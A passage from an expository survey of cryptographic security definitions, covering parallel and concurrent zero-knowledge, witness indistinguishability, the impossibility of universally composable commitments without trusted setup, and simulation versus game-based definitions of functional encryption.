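Lindell compares this rewinding, which UC forbids, to restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, which cannot detect that it was restored. A dishonest verifier may choose "heads" or "tails" by any method, but the commitments hide the simulator's guess, so each attempt succeeds about half the time and the simulator needs two attempts on average. The proof depends on this secrecy, because a verifier that could see inside the commitments could always announce the result the simulator had not guessed. A cheating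 prover cannot use the simulator's method because it cannot rewind a verifier that someone else is running.

### Forty runs at once

If the 40 runs happen one after another, the simulator finishes each before starting the next, so it needs about 2 × 40 = 80 attempts.

Designers prefer to do all the runs in parallel, since the whole proof then takes three messages. The prover sends 40 tables, the verifier announces 40 coin tosses, and the prover answers them all. But the simulator must now guess all 40 tosses correctly at once, which takes about 2⁴⁰ attempts, or a trillion. It can't keep the correct guesses and retry the others, because a dishonest verifier may compute every toss from all the commitments, so that changing one table can change every toss.

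This calculation shows that one simulator is too slow. It doesn't prove that parallel runs leak anything, or even that no other simulator would work.

Feige and Shamir proved that zero-knowledge protocols can stop being zero-knowledge when run in parallel, using a protocol they designed to fail this way. The prover knows the secret exponent w behind a public key γʷ. The verifier first tries to guess w. If it fails, as it almost always does, it says so, and the prover gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that the prover knows w. If the verifier claims to have guessed w, it must prove this to the prover, who then sends w. A single run is harmless because only a verifier that already knows w can make the prover send it.

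A dishonest verifier talks to two copies of the prover, admitting failure to the first and claiming success to the second. It then passes messages between them, so that the first copy's proof convinces the second, which sends w. Goldreich and Krawczyk's *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* gives another counterexample, which does not assume that any problem is hard but gives the prover unlimited computing power.

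These examples are contrived and do not directly apply to Blum's protocol. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved a more general theorem that covers it, about *black-box* simulators, which do not examine the verifier's program. If a three-message proof has a black-box simulator and a negligible chance of accepting a false statement, then some efficient program can decide whether the statement is true without a prover. The same holds for any fixed number of messages if the verifier sends only coin tosses.

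For protocols of this second kind, the argument uses the simulator as the deciding program, running it against an imaginary verifier that answers each new set of commitments with fresh random tosses. If the graph has a cycle, the simulator must produce a conversation that the verifier accepts. If the graph has none, each attempt has only a negligible chance of success, and an efficient simulator makes too few attempts for any to be likely to succeed. The simulator's success or failure therefore indicates whether the graph has a cycle. Few cryptographers believe that any efficient program can decide this for all graphs, so parallel runs of Blum's protocol almost certainly have no black-box simulator.

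Goldreich and Krawczyk found it hard to imagine how a simulator could benefit from more than black-box access. Boaz Barak showed how in 2001, so Goldreich later described the black-box theorem as weak evidence that parallel runs are not zero-knowledge.

Stronger evidence came much later. Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, credit two 2019 papers with showing that parallel runs of some classic protocols, including a natural variant of Blum's, are not zero-knowledge under a standard assumption. They prove the same for parallel runs of a protocol in which the prover commits to a three-colouring of a graph and the verifier checks the colours at the two ends of one edge. Their proof assumes that linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve. It also uses a natural commitment scheme, so a specially designed scheme might still make the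 parallel protocol zero-knowledge.

In the attack behind these results, the verifier replaces its coin tosses with a hash of the prover's commitments. With a suitable hash function, no efficient prover can find commitments for a false statement that hash to a challenge it can answer. A simulator for this verifier would produce accepted conversations for true statements but not for false ones, so it too could be used to distinguish the two. In this case, reading the verifier's program does not help the simulator.

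This attack gives the verifier a record that would convince other people that the cycle exists, though it does not reveal the cycle. A simulator could not have supplied that record. This is harmful in some applications, but Feige and Shamir point out that such evidence is sometimes desirable. They also note that a digital signature could not be zero-knowledge, because anyone could then forge it by running the simulator.

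*Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) uses another gap between failing a definition and being open to attack. By a classical theorem, no zero-knowledge proof can both consist of a single message and guarantee that false statements have no proofs. Ilango constructs "effectively zero-knowledge" proofs that have both properties. The underlying idea, Ilango explained in a talk, is that a system may be insecure even though nobody can prove it, and that such a system is secure for nearly all practical purposes.

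### Protocols that a simulator can handle

Changing the protocol can make parallel runs zero-knowledge in the standard sense. In a version by Goldreich and Ariel Kahan, the verifier commits to all its challenges before the prover sends its commitments. The simulator first sends commitments to meaningless values and waits for the verifier to open its challenges. It then rewinds to the point just after the verifier committed and sends new commitments that let it answer those challenges.

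The full proof is more complicated. A dishonest verifier may refuse to open its challenges most of the time, which forces the simulator to retry. The refusal rate may also differ slightly between meaningless commitments and ones that fit the challenges. Lindell shows that even a negligible difference can make the simulator's expected running time exponential. To prevent this, Goldreich and Kahan's simulator first estimates the refusal rate and uses the estimate to limit its retries.

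Concurrent runs are harder still. Many dishonest verifiers can cooperate and can start, delay and interleave their conversations as they please, so when the simulator rewinds one conversation, it may undo its progress in others. Canetti, Kilian and colleagues (2001), in *Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge Requires Ω̃(log n) Rounds*, proved that for any statement the verifier could not efficiently check alone, a protocol with a black-box simulator needs a number of rounds that grows roughly with the logarithm of the security parameter. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2002), in *Concurrent Zero Knowledge Proofs with Logarithmic Round-Complexity*, found protocols that stay zero-knowledge in concurrent runs and need only slightly more rounds than this minimum.

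### A game about two witnesses

Feige and Shamir's alternative, *witness indistinguishability*, requires only that the verifier cannot tell which witness the prover is using. For Hamiltonian cycles, the game is as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a graph and two Hamiltonian cycles in it, w₀ and w₁.
2. The challenger picks one of the two at random and uses it to run the honest prover. The attacker plays the verifier and need not follow the protocol.
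3. The attacker guesses which cycle the challenger used.

The protocol is witness indistinguishable if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Every zero-knowledge protocol meets this definition because the simulator produces its conversation without a witness. Real conversations with w₀ and w₁ are both indistinguishable from the same simulated conversation, and hence from each other. A single run of Blum's protocol is therefore witness indistinguishable.

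Feige and Shamir proved that this property, unlike zero knowledge, survives parallel runs. For 40 runs, the argument goes like this:

1. Imagine 41 scenarios. In scenario 0, the prover uses w₀ in every run. In scenario 1, it uses w₁ in the first run and w₀ in the rest, and so on up to scenario 40, where it uses w₁ throughout.
2. Suppose an attacker's probability of answering "w₁" differs by δ between scenarios 0 and 40. Then two neighbouring scenarios, i − 1 and i, must differ by at least δ/40.
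3. These neighbours differ only in run i. A new attacker, playing the game for a single run, can use this. It passes the messages of run i between the old attacker and the real prover, and plays the prover itself in the other 39 runs. It can do so because it knows both cycles.
4. The old attacker is now in scenario i − 1 or scenario i, depending on which cycle the real prover is using. By repeating its answer, the new attacker gets a difference of at least δ/40 in a single run.

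So if no efficient attacker achieves a difference above 2⁻⁸⁰ in one run, none achieves a difference in 40 runs above 40 × 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than 2⁻⁷⁴.

The argument does not depend on the order of the messages. The runs can overlap in any way and involve different statements, provers and protocols, provided that all the protocols are witness indistinguishable and everyone's program is efficient. The new attacker plays all the other participants. It never rewinds anyone or guesses a challenge, because it has a valid cycle and can answer either heads or tails. The zero-knowledge simulator has to guess because it has no cycle. Forty parallel runs of Blum's protocol therefore give a three-message proof that is witness indistinguishable and that a cheating prover passes about once in a trillion attempts.

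### Statements with only one witness

The game gives no protection when there is only one witness. A public key γˣ in a suitable group, for example, corresponds to exactly one secret exponent x. If a login protocol has the user prove that she knows x by sending it to the server, the attacker cannot name two different witnesses. It therefore has nothing to distinguish, and the protocol satisfies the definition perfectly. The protocol is not zero-knowledge, because a simulator would have to compute x from γˣ.

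Even when a statement has several witnesses, witness indistinguishability may not hide everything about them. If every Hamiltonian cycle in a graph uses the same edge, the prover can reveal that edge without revealing which cycle it knows.

Feige and Shamir knew that the definition is trivial when a statement has only one witness, so they changed the statement to have two. In a login system, the user generates two key pairs, publishes both public keys, and deletes one of the secret keys at random. To log in, she proves that she knows the secret key for at least one of the public keys, without revealing which.

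With this change, the game implies that a dishonest server cannot find either secret, which is what a user would want. Suppose a server could output one of the two secrets with probability 10% after watching logins. Someone could use it to find the secret behind an unrelated public key, y. She generates a key pair, presents its public key and y in random order, and logs in with the secret she knows. Since the server cannot tell which secret she is using, the one it finds will belong to y about half the time. She therefore recovers the secret behind y with probability about 5%, which contradicts the assumption that such secrets are hard to compute.

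Feige and Shamir call this guarantee *witness hiding*. It protects the witness as a whole, but they left open whether individual bits might leak. When a statement has only one witness, even this guarantee can be hard to prove. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Arthur-Merlin Witness Hiding Protocols*, Haitner, Rosen and Shaltiel show that for some distributions of statements, black-box techniques cannot prove that parallel runs of the Hamiltonian-cycle protocol are witness hiding.

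### Zero knowledge from an artificial witness

A simulator can also use a second witness. Suppose the verifier first creates a secret. The prover then gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that either the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle or the prover knows the verifier's secret. An honest prover uses the cycle as its witness, while the simulator uses the secret, and the verifier cannot tell which was used.

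For this to work, the simulator must be able to obtain the secret, but a real prover must not. The verifier therefore has to prove that it knows the secret, using a witness-hiding protocol. The simulator can extract the secret by rewinding the verifier, which a real prover can't do. It can then answer all 40 challenges without guessing any of them.

Feige and Shamir's own construction puts the secret into the commitment scheme. The verifier sets up a scheme with a *trapdoor*, which lets its owner open a commitment as either 0 or 1, and proves that it knows the trapdoor. The prover then uses this scheme in its proof. A simulator that has extracted the trapdoor can send its commitments, wait for the challenges, and open each table to match. This gives a five-message zero-knowledge protocol for any statement with an efficiently checkable witness, assuming only that some functions are easy to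 compute and hard to invert. It protects the verifier only against efficient cheating provers, since a prover with unlimited time could work out the trapdoor.

### Repetition and replacement

UC definitions compose, but not all simulation-based definitions do, and some game-based ones do. The original definition of zero knowledge did not guarantee security even for two runs in sequence. In Goldreich and Krawczyk's counterexample, the verifier sends the prover a random string. If the string belongs to a certain set, the prover answers with valuable information, and otherwise it sends back a string from the set. An efficient verifier has almost no chance of finding such a string on its own, and the one it receives looks random, so a single run is zero-knowledge. In a second run, the verifier sends the string it received in the first, and the prover reveals the information.

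Cryptographers repaired the definition by letting the verifier begin with any extra information, including anything it learned earlier. Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that the stronger version still holds when proofs are run in sequence. Witness indistinguishability gives the attacker extra information from the beginning, and the argument for 40 runs relies on this. In both cases, composition depends on what the definition allows the attacker to know, which has little to do with whether it uses a simulator. The witness indistinguishability game fulfils Canetti's hope for a definition that describes one run and covers many.

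The game, however, guarantees only that the verifier still cannot tell witnesses apart. It does not let a designer replace the protocol with a trusted party, as the composition theorems for simulation do. Someone who uses a witness-indistinguishable proof in a larger system must make sure that a second witness exists and then work out what hiding the choice achieves there, as in the login example. Feige and Shamir considered their definitions inadequate where the verifier must not gain the ability to perform any new task. That requirement still calls for a simulator, and for a protocol for which the simulator works even when runs overlap.

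## Commitments, where the simulation definition cannot be met without setup

The sealed envelopes in Blum's protocol are commitments, and a commitment is a two-party protocol that needs its own definition of security. Two short games provide one, and ordinary schemes satisfy both. The UC definition instead compares a commitment with a trusted party that stores a bit and later announces it. *Universally Composable Commitments* (Canetti and Fischlin, 2001) proved that no two-party protocol can meet this definition unless some trusted setup exists before the protocol starts.

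### Hiding and binding

A commitment protocol has two phases. Alice first commits to a bit b, and later opens the commitment, which reveals b to Bob. Datta, Derek and colleagues (2006), in *Games and the Impossibility of Realizable Ideal Functionality*, state the two standard requirements as follows:

- *Hiding.* The challenger plays Alice and commits to a random bit. The attacker plays Bob and guesses the bit before the opening.
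- *Binding.* The attacker plays Alice and makes a commitment. The challenger then picks a random bit and asks the attacker to open the commitment as that bit.

In both games, the attacker's chance of success may exceed 1/2 by at most a negligible amount. Correctness is again a separate requirement.

A scheme by Moni Naor satisfies both. It uses a *pseudorandom generator* G, which stretches a random n-bit string r into a 4n-bit string that no efficient test can tell from a random one:

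1. Bob sends Alice a random 4n-bit string σ.
2. Alice picks a random r. She sends y = G(r) to commit to 0, or y = G(r) ⊕ σ to commit to 1.
3. To open, Alice sends b and r, and Bob recomputes y.

The scheme hides the bit because both kinds of y look random. To open y either way, Alice would need strings r₀ and r₁ with G(r₀) = G(r₁) ⊕ σ, so σ = G(r₀) ⊕ G(r₁). There are only 2²ⁿ pairs of n-bit strings, so at most 2²ⁿ of the 2⁴ⁿ possible values of σ allow this. The probability that a random σ is one of them is therefore at most 2⁻²ⁿ, however much computing power Alice has. *String commitment from unstructured noise* (2025) notes that commitments follow from the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

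Both games describe a single run, and Naor's scheme can fail when two runs overlap. Suppose Alice and Mallory play matching pennies. Each commits to heads or tails, then both open their commitments, and Mallory wins if the choices differ.

1. Alice sends σ for Mallory's commitment to her. Mallory sends the same σ back for her commitment to him.
2. Alice sends y. Mallory sends y ⊕ σ, which is a commitment to the opposite bit.
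3. Alice opens with b and r. Mallory opens with 1 − b and the same r.

Alice's check succeeds and Mallory wins every time, although he has broken neither hiding nor binding and never knew her choice before she revealed it.

A ban on repeated strings would stop this trick. A stronger requirement, *non-malleability*, addresses the general problem by preventing an attacker who has received a commitment from committing to a related value in another copy of the same protocol. But different protocols can still interfere with each other. Canetti and Fischlin write that it is easy to construct two protocols that are each non-malleable on their own but together let an attacker who receives a commitment in one make a related commitment in the other.

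### The trusted party

Canetti and Fischlin's ideal functionality, F_com, is a direct description of the envelope:

1. Alice sends the trusted party a bit b. It records b and tells Bob and the attacker only that Alice has committed. It ignores any further commitment from her in this run.
2. When Alice asks to open, the trusted party sends b to Bob and the attacker, and stops.

Mallory's trick does not work with a trusted party, because he would have to give it an actual bit while Alice's was still secret, and he could do no better than guess hers.

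The simulator has two tasks. If the attacker controls Bob, the simulator must produce a convincing commitment before it receives the bit, and later open it as whichever bit the trusted party announces. If the attacker controls Alice, the simulator must extract the bit she committed to from her messages, and submit it to the trusted party before Bob is told of any commitment. It must do both without rewinding the environment. The impossibility proof uses only the second task, so the obstacle differs from the commitment problem for encryption, where the simulator must make an earlier ciphertext consistent with a message it learns later.

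### How the simulator becomes an attack

Suppose that a two-party protocol meets the UC definition without setup, and that honest runs end with Bob accepting the right bit. Canetti and Fischlin derive a contradiction:

1. The environment secretly picks a random bit b and composes Alice's messages by following the honest program for committing to b. The attacker controls Alice but merely passes messages between the environment and an honest Bob. Once Bob reports a commitment, the environment has Alice open it and checks that Bob outputs b. In the real system, he does.
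2. In the ideal system, a simulator takes the attacker's place. Bob reports a commitment only after the trusted party has recorded a bit, so the simulator has to submit one before the opening begins.
3. The trusted party later announces the recorded bit. The environment would notice if this often differed from b, so the simulator must almost always submit b.
4. The simulator has found b using only the messages an honest committer sends. It could not rewind their source, and it had no secret information from a trusted setup. Any receiver is in the same position.
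5. Now let a dishonest Bob face an honest Alice who commits to a random bit. Bob runs a copy of the simulator, feeds it Alice's messages and sends her its replies. When the copy tries to submit a bit to the trusted party, Bob reads it.
6. This bit is almost always Alice's, and she has not opened her commitment. The protocol is therefore not hiding.

A better simulator would let Bob learn the bit more reliably. If the environment's advantage in step 3 were at most 1%, for example, Bob would learn the bit at least 99% of the time.

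This theorem covers all simulators, while Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem about zero-knowledge proofs covers only black-box ones. It holds even if the designer of the simulator knows the environment's program, because the environment chooses b at random while it runs. The theorem does not apply to protocols that never finish, which can be secure because they do nothing, or to protocols in which other parties help and most of them are honest. In the second case, the simulator can play the honest helpers and see messages that an attacker controlling a minority would not.

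As with encryption when keys are revealed, one can tell little about a scheme's quality from its failure to meet the definition. Naor's scheme fails because it hides the bit from the simulator as well as from Bob. A non-malleable scheme, which would have protected Alice from Mallory, fails for the same reason.

### Whether a different trusted party would help

Datta and colleagues proved that no ideal functionality that matches the two games can be realised without setup. This rules out even trusted parties less demanding than F_com, such as one that lets the attacker replace the committer's name, so that commitments are no longer authenticated.

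Their answer depends on what "matches" means. They require the functionality to be correct with high probability, and to satisfy hiding and binding with an advantage of exactly zero for any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. F_com qualifies because it gives Bob no information about b before the opening and gives Alice no way to change b.

The proof applies the simulation argument twice. Suppose a protocol realises some matching functionality F. In a run where Bob is corrupt, the definition allows one to replace Alice's part of the protocol with F and a simulator S, which together can commit to a bit and open it convincingly. In a run where Alice is corrupt and uses this combination, one can replace Bob's part with another copy of F and a simulator S′. The result is a chain:

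Alice – F – S – S′ – F – Bob

Alice can run the left half of the chain on her computer, and Bob can run the right half on his. A trusted party no longer connects them, so the chain is an ordinary two-party protocol. But the guarantee of each copy of F still holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, so the protocol would be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding.

No commitment protocol can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If it is perfectly hiding, Alice's messages in the first phase are equally likely whether she commits to 0 or to 1. With unlimited time, she can therefore commit to 0, search for random choices that would have produced the same messages for 1, and open the commitment as 1.

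Without the requirement about unlimited attackers, a "functionality" could run Naor's scheme, and Naor's scheme would realise it trivially. A definition that allowed this would be useless as a specification, because a reader would have to go back to the game and the proof about G to learn whether the ideal system hides the bit. Datta and colleagues defend the requirement on these grounds, saying that an ideal functionality should be evidently secure and easier to reason about than a real protocol. They report that the requirement agrees with every example they found in the literature.

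The requirement that the attacker's advantage be exactly zero is harder to defend. One of the variants Datta and colleagues say they have ruled out lets the attacker change the committed bit after guessing an internal secret of the functionality. That attacker would have a tiny advantage in the binding game, so the variant seems to fall outside their own definition. This matters little for the conclusion, since the argument against perfect protocols also works when small errors are allowed. A more serious limit is that useful specifications may exist between a perfect envelope and a copy of the protocol. Datta and colleagues suggest one candidate, in which attackers have unlimited computing power but may query the system only polynomially often.

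Their theorem extends to any functionality from which one could build a perfect commitment. One example is a strong form of *group signature*, in which a member signs for the group anonymously, but someone can later trace the signer. In a group of two, the choice of signer can serve as the committed bit. Anonymity hides the bit, and traceability prevents the committer from lying about it later. Another example is encryption that guarantees ciphertext integrity, when the key becomes public after use. Both have game-based definitions that real schemes satisfy under standard assumptions.

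### A public string with a trapdoor

If a dishonest Bob could use any simulator that succeeds, the obvious remedy is to give the simulator something Bob lacks. One way is to use a *common reference string*, which a trusted party draws from a fixed distribution and publishes before the protocol starts. In the ideal system, the simulator generates the string itself and can plant trapdoors in it.

Canetti and Fischlin's first protocol adapts Naor's scheme. The public string contains σ and the public keys of two generators, G₀ and G₁. Alice commits to 0 by sending G₀(r) and to 1 by sending G₁(r) ⊕ σ. The generators have secret keys, which allow their holder to recognise the generators' outputs, but in the real system nobody has these keys. The simulator generates the keys itself and can perform both of its tasks:

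- To make a commitment that opens either way, it sets σ = G₀(r₀) ⊕ G₁(r₁) and sends G₀(r₀). It can open this as 0 with r₀, or as 1 with r₁, because G₁(r₁) ⊕ σ is the same string.
- To read a commitment from the attacker, it uses the secret key of G₀ to check whether the commitment is an output of G₀. If so, the bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

The planted σ is one of the rare strings that would let Alice cheat in Naor's scheme, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a random string.

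This also solves the problem of parallel zero-knowledge proofs. Canetti and Fischlin take many parallel runs of Blum's protocol, replace the envelopes with F_com, and have the prover commit to the relabelling too. The simulator plays the trusted party in its interaction with the attacker. If the attacker is the verifier, the simulator announces that the prover has committed, waits for all the coin tosses, and only then decides what the commitments contain, so it doesn't have to guess 40 tosses. If the attacker is the prover, the simulator can read the relabelling and translate an opened cycle back to the original graph. With F_com, this proof needs no assumption that any problem is hard. Later work showed that commitments suffice for practically any other task.

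Users must trust whoever produces the string. Anyone who kept the secret keys could read other people's commitments, and anyone who had planted σ could open their own either way. Even an honest mistake may matter. Canetti, Pass and shelat observe in *Cryptography from Sunspots* that the security proofs for all known protocols of this kind fail if the string's actual distribution differs slightly from the specified one. In a survey of setup assumptions, Canetti writes that the meaning of the guarantee depends on whether real systems can provide the assumed setup.

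The composition theorem also requires a fresh string for each copy of the protocol, so the first protocol needs a new part of the string for every committed bit. If two people share a part, one can resend the other's commitment as his own. Canetti and Fischlin's second protocol reuses one short string for any number of commitments. It relies on a potentially stronger hardness assumption, and it encrypts the committer's identity inside each commitment to prevent copying.

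### Proofs that Alice cannot deny

Pass (2003), in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model*, identified a subtler drawback of letting the simulator choose the string, the possible loss of *deniability*. Suppose Alice gives Bob a zero-knowledge proof without a reference string. If Bob shows the conversation to Carol, Alice can deny it by saying that Bob made it up by running the simulator.

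With a reference string, a zero-knowledge proof can consist of one message, which Bob can forward to Carol to convince her too. The simulator can also produce a proof, but only for a string it chooses. Bob has to use the published string, for which he has no trapdoor, so Alice cannot claim that he made the proof up. The protocol still meets the UC definition of zero knowledge, even though the trusted party in that definition tells Bob only that the statement is true and gives him nothing to forward.

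Pass repaired the definition by giving the simulator the published string instead of letting it choose one. He then showed that this removes most of the string's benefit, because any protocol that meets the stricter definition can be turned into a zero-knowledge protocol without a reference string, with a little extra communication. The two parties jointly toss coins to produce a string and then run the original protocol with it. The known limits on black-box simulators without setup therefore apply again, including the one on three-message proofs. A random oracle allows more, and Pass used one to construct a deniable two-message protocol.

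Deniability is essential to some authentication protocols, but other applications can do without it. Pass also proved a limited guarantee for the original definition. If people use the string only for zero-knowledge proofs that the prover knows a witness, receiving such proofs does not let an attacker use any protocol of this kind to prove something it could not have proved before.

Canetti, Dodis and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup*, traced the problem to the UC framework, which treats the reference string as part of a single run and gives the environment no direct access to it. In practice, everyone would use the same published string. Their generalised framework gives the environment direct access and also makes the string part of the ideal system, so the simulator has to use the string as given.

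Commitment then becomes impossible again, by essentially the same proof. A simulator that receives the string from outside has no more information about it than Bob, so Bob can run the simulator against Alice. The result covers any setup that provides only public information, including a random oracle that the simulator cannot control. A public string had helped only when the simulator could generate it and so hold secret information about it.

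### Setup with private information

Canetti and colleagues offer two kinds of setup that avoid the second impossibility. One adapts an idea from *Universally Composable Protocols with Relaxed Set-up Assumptions*, by Barak, Canetti and colleagues. Each person registers a public key once with an authority, which ensures that they can obtain the matching secret key. The simulator can then use the secret keys of the people the attacker controls. To run that simulator against Alice, a dishonest Bob would need her secret key.

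The other is an *augmented* reference string. The string is public, but the authority will also derive a personal secret key from it for any party that asks, which honest parties never need to do. The simulator uses only the keys of corrupt parties, which they could have obtained themselves, so the simulation gives the attacker no power over honest parties. By contrast, with an ordinary reference string, the simulator has a trapdoor that would break everyone's security.

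Both solutions restore deniability and allow practically any task. They also replace a published string with an authority that must deal with individuals and keep a secret. The commitment protocol for the augmented string does stay secure if the secret leaks after the commitment phase. Canetti and colleagues argue that some interaction of this kind is unavoidable because no purely public setup is enough.

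More recent work mostly keeps the UC definition and varies the setup. *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) studies a shared random oracle that discloses some of the queries made to it, and proves that even this oracle cannot support a protocol with one round to commit and one to open. *Performance of Practical Quantum Oblivious Key Distribution* (2025) bases a quantum protocol on commitments that are UC-secure with a random oracle, provided that everyone queries the oracle with ordinary rather than quantum inputs. *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions* (2025) uses devices whose responses depend on manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. The difficult case is when the attacker builds the devices and they can communicate. In choosing a setup, the designer has to decide whether an idealised hash function or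 a special device is easier to trust than whoever generates a common reference string.

### Simulators with more time

Another reply is to keep the protocol free of setup and allow the simulator more than polynomial time. In Naor's scheme, it could then read a commitment by trying all 2ⁿ values of r. Step 5 of the impossibility proof fails because an efficient Bob cannot run this simulator. The simulator's other task, opening a commitment both ways, requires a different scheme, since for most values of σ this is impossible with Naor's commitments, however long the simulator runs. The designer needs a protocol in which a sufficiently long computation can break binding as well as hiding.

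A simulator that takes, say, 2⁸⁰ steps shows only that whatever an efficient attacker achieves in the real system, someone with that much computing power could achieve in the ideal one. For F_com alone, this guarantee is as good as before, because no amount of computation extracts a bit that the trusted party has not sent. But if the larger system also uses signatures that a program could forge in 2⁸⁰ steps, the simulation argument no longer rules out that the commitment protocol helps an efficient attacker to forge one. The designer therefore has to choose every other component to withstand the simulator's computing power.

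Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that relaxed versions of UC allow general tasks with no setup beyond authenticated communication. They call the resulting guarantees "significantly weaker" because they do not cover execution alongside arbitrary other protocols, which is the case UC was adopted to handle.

### What composition itself requires

Lindell (2003), in *General Composition and Universal Composability in Secure Multiparty Computation*, largely ruled out a less strict definition than UC that would still compose but allow commitments without setup. The goal of composition is that a protocol should remain as good as its trusted party when it runs alongside arbitrary other protocols. Canetti had shown that UC guarantees this. Lindell proved a near converse, that any protocol achieving the goal must satisfy a slightly relaxed version of UC in which the simulator may depend on the environment.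 This holds because the arbitrary other protocols include one whose participants carry out the environment's program.

Canetti and Fischlin had also proved their theorem for this relaxed version. So without setup, no two-party commitment protocol can meet any definition that guarantees general composition.

This means that UC is not excessively strict, but the style of definition still matters. Lindell's goal already refers to a trusted party and requires that nobody in any surrounding system can notice the replacement. A game can require less. For example, some protocols achieve non-malleability without setup. The user then has to check that the game covers the attacks that matter. Datta and colleagues suggest developing this into *conditional* composition, where a protocol's guarantee holds in every environment that satisfies stated conditions. They regard games as a very limited form of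 it, since a game already covers any larger system whose behaviour one can translate into moves in the game.

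## Functional encryption and program obfuscation, where full simulation is impossible

A random oracle or a trusted public string made the simulation-based definitions of encryption and commitment achievable. In functional encryption, a key reveals one function of the hidden data, and for some functions no scheme can meet the simulation-based definition, even with a random oracle. The natural game-based definition is too weak, because a scheme can satisfy it while publishing the message. Program obfuscation has a similar pair of definitions. The simulation-based one fails because of an attack that recovers real secrets. The game-based one looked weak when cryptographers proposed it, but it later led to functional encryption for arbitrary functions.

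### Keys for one function of the data

With ordinary encryption, whoever has the key can read the whole message, and everyone else learns at most its length. In 2011, *Functional Encryption* by Boneh, Sahai and Waters gave the first general definition of schemes with finer control over what a key reveals. In one of their examples, a cloud service stores encrypted photographs, and the police want it to find those that show a particular face. A functional key would let the service detect that face and learn nothing else about the pictures.

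A functional encryption scheme has four algorithms:

1. *Setup.* An authority generates a public key and a master secret key.
2. *Key generation.* The authority uses the master key to make a key for a function f.
3. *Encryption.* Anyone can encrypt a message x with the public key.
4. *Decryption.* The holder of the key for f computes f(x) from the ciphertext.

The specification also states what everyone may learn without a key, such as the length of x.

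Ordinary public-key encryption is functional encryption with a single key, for the function f(x) = x. In *identity-based encryption*, a message consists of a name and a text, and Bob's key returns the text if the name is "Bob" and nothing otherwise. *Attribute-based encryption* replaces the name with a policy, such as "doctors in the cardiology department". If anyone can read the name or policy from the ciphertext, the scheme has a *public index*.

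### A scheme that publishes the message

The game extends the one for ordinary encryption:

1. The challenger runs the setup and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker requests keys for functions of its choice.
3. The attacker submits two messages, m₀ and m₁, and receives an encryption of one of them.
4. The attacker may request more keys, and then guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

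The attacker's two messages must satisfy f(m₀) = f(m₁) for every function f whose key the attacker obtains, and must also match in any information that everyone is allowed to learn. Without this rule, an attacker with the key for detecting a face could submit one photograph with the face and one without it, then win simply by decrypting.

If only a few functions are permitted, a simple scheme satisfies the game-based definition. The authority generates an ordinary key pair for each function, and the sender encrypts f₁(x) under the first public key, f₂(x) under the second, and so on. A key for f₁ decrypts only the first part of the ciphertext. The rule ensures that the decrypted parts are the same for m₀ and m₁, and ordinary encryption hides the others. The scheme is impractical for a large family of functions because every ciphertext needs a part for each permitted function.

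Boneh and colleagues used a *one-way permutation* to show that a bad scheme can satisfy the game-based definition. This function, π, maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose hospitals give each patient a long random identifier x and allow a researcher to learn only π(x). The researcher can tell when two records belong to the same patient but cannot find the identifier.

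In a correct scheme, the hospital encrypts π(x) with ordinary public-key encryption and the researcher has the decryption key. In a faulty scheme, the hospital encrypts x itself and trusts the researcher to apply π after decrypting. The researcher can simply read x. Yet the faulty scheme passes the game:

1. If the attacker has the researcher's key, its messages must satisfy π(m₀) = π(m₁).
2. Since π is one-to-one, m₀ and m₁ must be the same message.
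3. The attacker therefore has nothing to distinguish, and guesses correctly half the time.
4. If the attacker does not have the key, ordinary encryption hides the message.

In the simplest version of the example, everyone may learn π(x) and there are no other keys. The scheme can then "encrypt" x as x itself and still satisfy the game-based definition.

The game rules nothing out here, for the same reason as in a proof with only one witness. Boneh and colleagues conclude that the game does not account for what a function hides *computationally*. Because π(x) determines x, the game lets anyone who may learn π(x) learn x too, however long it would take to compute x from π(x).

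### Simulation and identity-based encryption

The simulation-based definition compares this attacker with a simulator that never sees a real ciphertext. The simulator receives only what everyone is allowed to learn about the messages, and can ask a trusted party for the value f(x) of particular functions f on a message x. Its output must be indistinguishable from the attacker's.

The comparison also includes the list of functions that the attacker or the simulator asked for. De Caro and Iovino point out in *On the Power of Rewinding Simulators in Functional Encryption* that the simulator could otherwise ask for the function f(x) = x and simulate any scheme perfectly. The faulty hospital scheme fails this definition because an attacker with the researcher's key can output x, while a simulator receives only π(x) and would have to invert π.

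The definition also rejects every identity-based encryption scheme. Boneh and colleagues proved this by adapting the counting argument for ordinary encryption, which depends on the simulator fixing a ciphertext before it learns the message. They used a weaker version of the definition, in which the simulator only has to present a complete record at the end. It could therefore try to learn the messages first and make up the ciphertexts afterwards. Their attacker prevents this by hashing the ciphertexts. Suppose that decryption keys have 1,000 bits:

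1. The attacker chooses 1,128 random bits and receives encryptions of them, all addressed to Alice.
2. It hashes the public key and the ciphertexts to get a string w, and requests the key for a user named w.
3. It then requests Alice's key and decrypts the bits.

In a convincing record, the request for w must come before the request for Alice's key. Since w depends on the ciphertexts, the simulator must produce them before it can ask the trusted party for Alice's messages. It then has to make up a 1,000-bit key that opens these fixed ciphertexts to 1,128 random bits. Such a key exists with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

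Boneh and colleagues' proof treats the hash as a random oracle that the simulator cannot control. De Caro and Iovino credit Mihir Bellare and Adam O'Neill with a version that needs only a real hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. In both versions, the attacker reads only messages for which it has requested the key, so the failure to simulate does not show that the scheme leaks information.

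### Where a random oracle is enough

Nielsen's random-oracle technique for ordinary encryption also works here. The sender encrypts a random string r for Alice and masks the message with the oracle's output H(r). The simulator doesn't set H(r) until the attacker requests Alice's key.

Boneh and colleagues proved that this change makes any public-index scheme that passes the game also satisfy the simulation-based definition. The proof uses the game to show that an attacker without a suitable key is extremely unlikely to ask for H(r) before the simulator has set it. The game is therefore adequate for identity-based and attribute-based encryption with a public index, if one accepts the random oracle.

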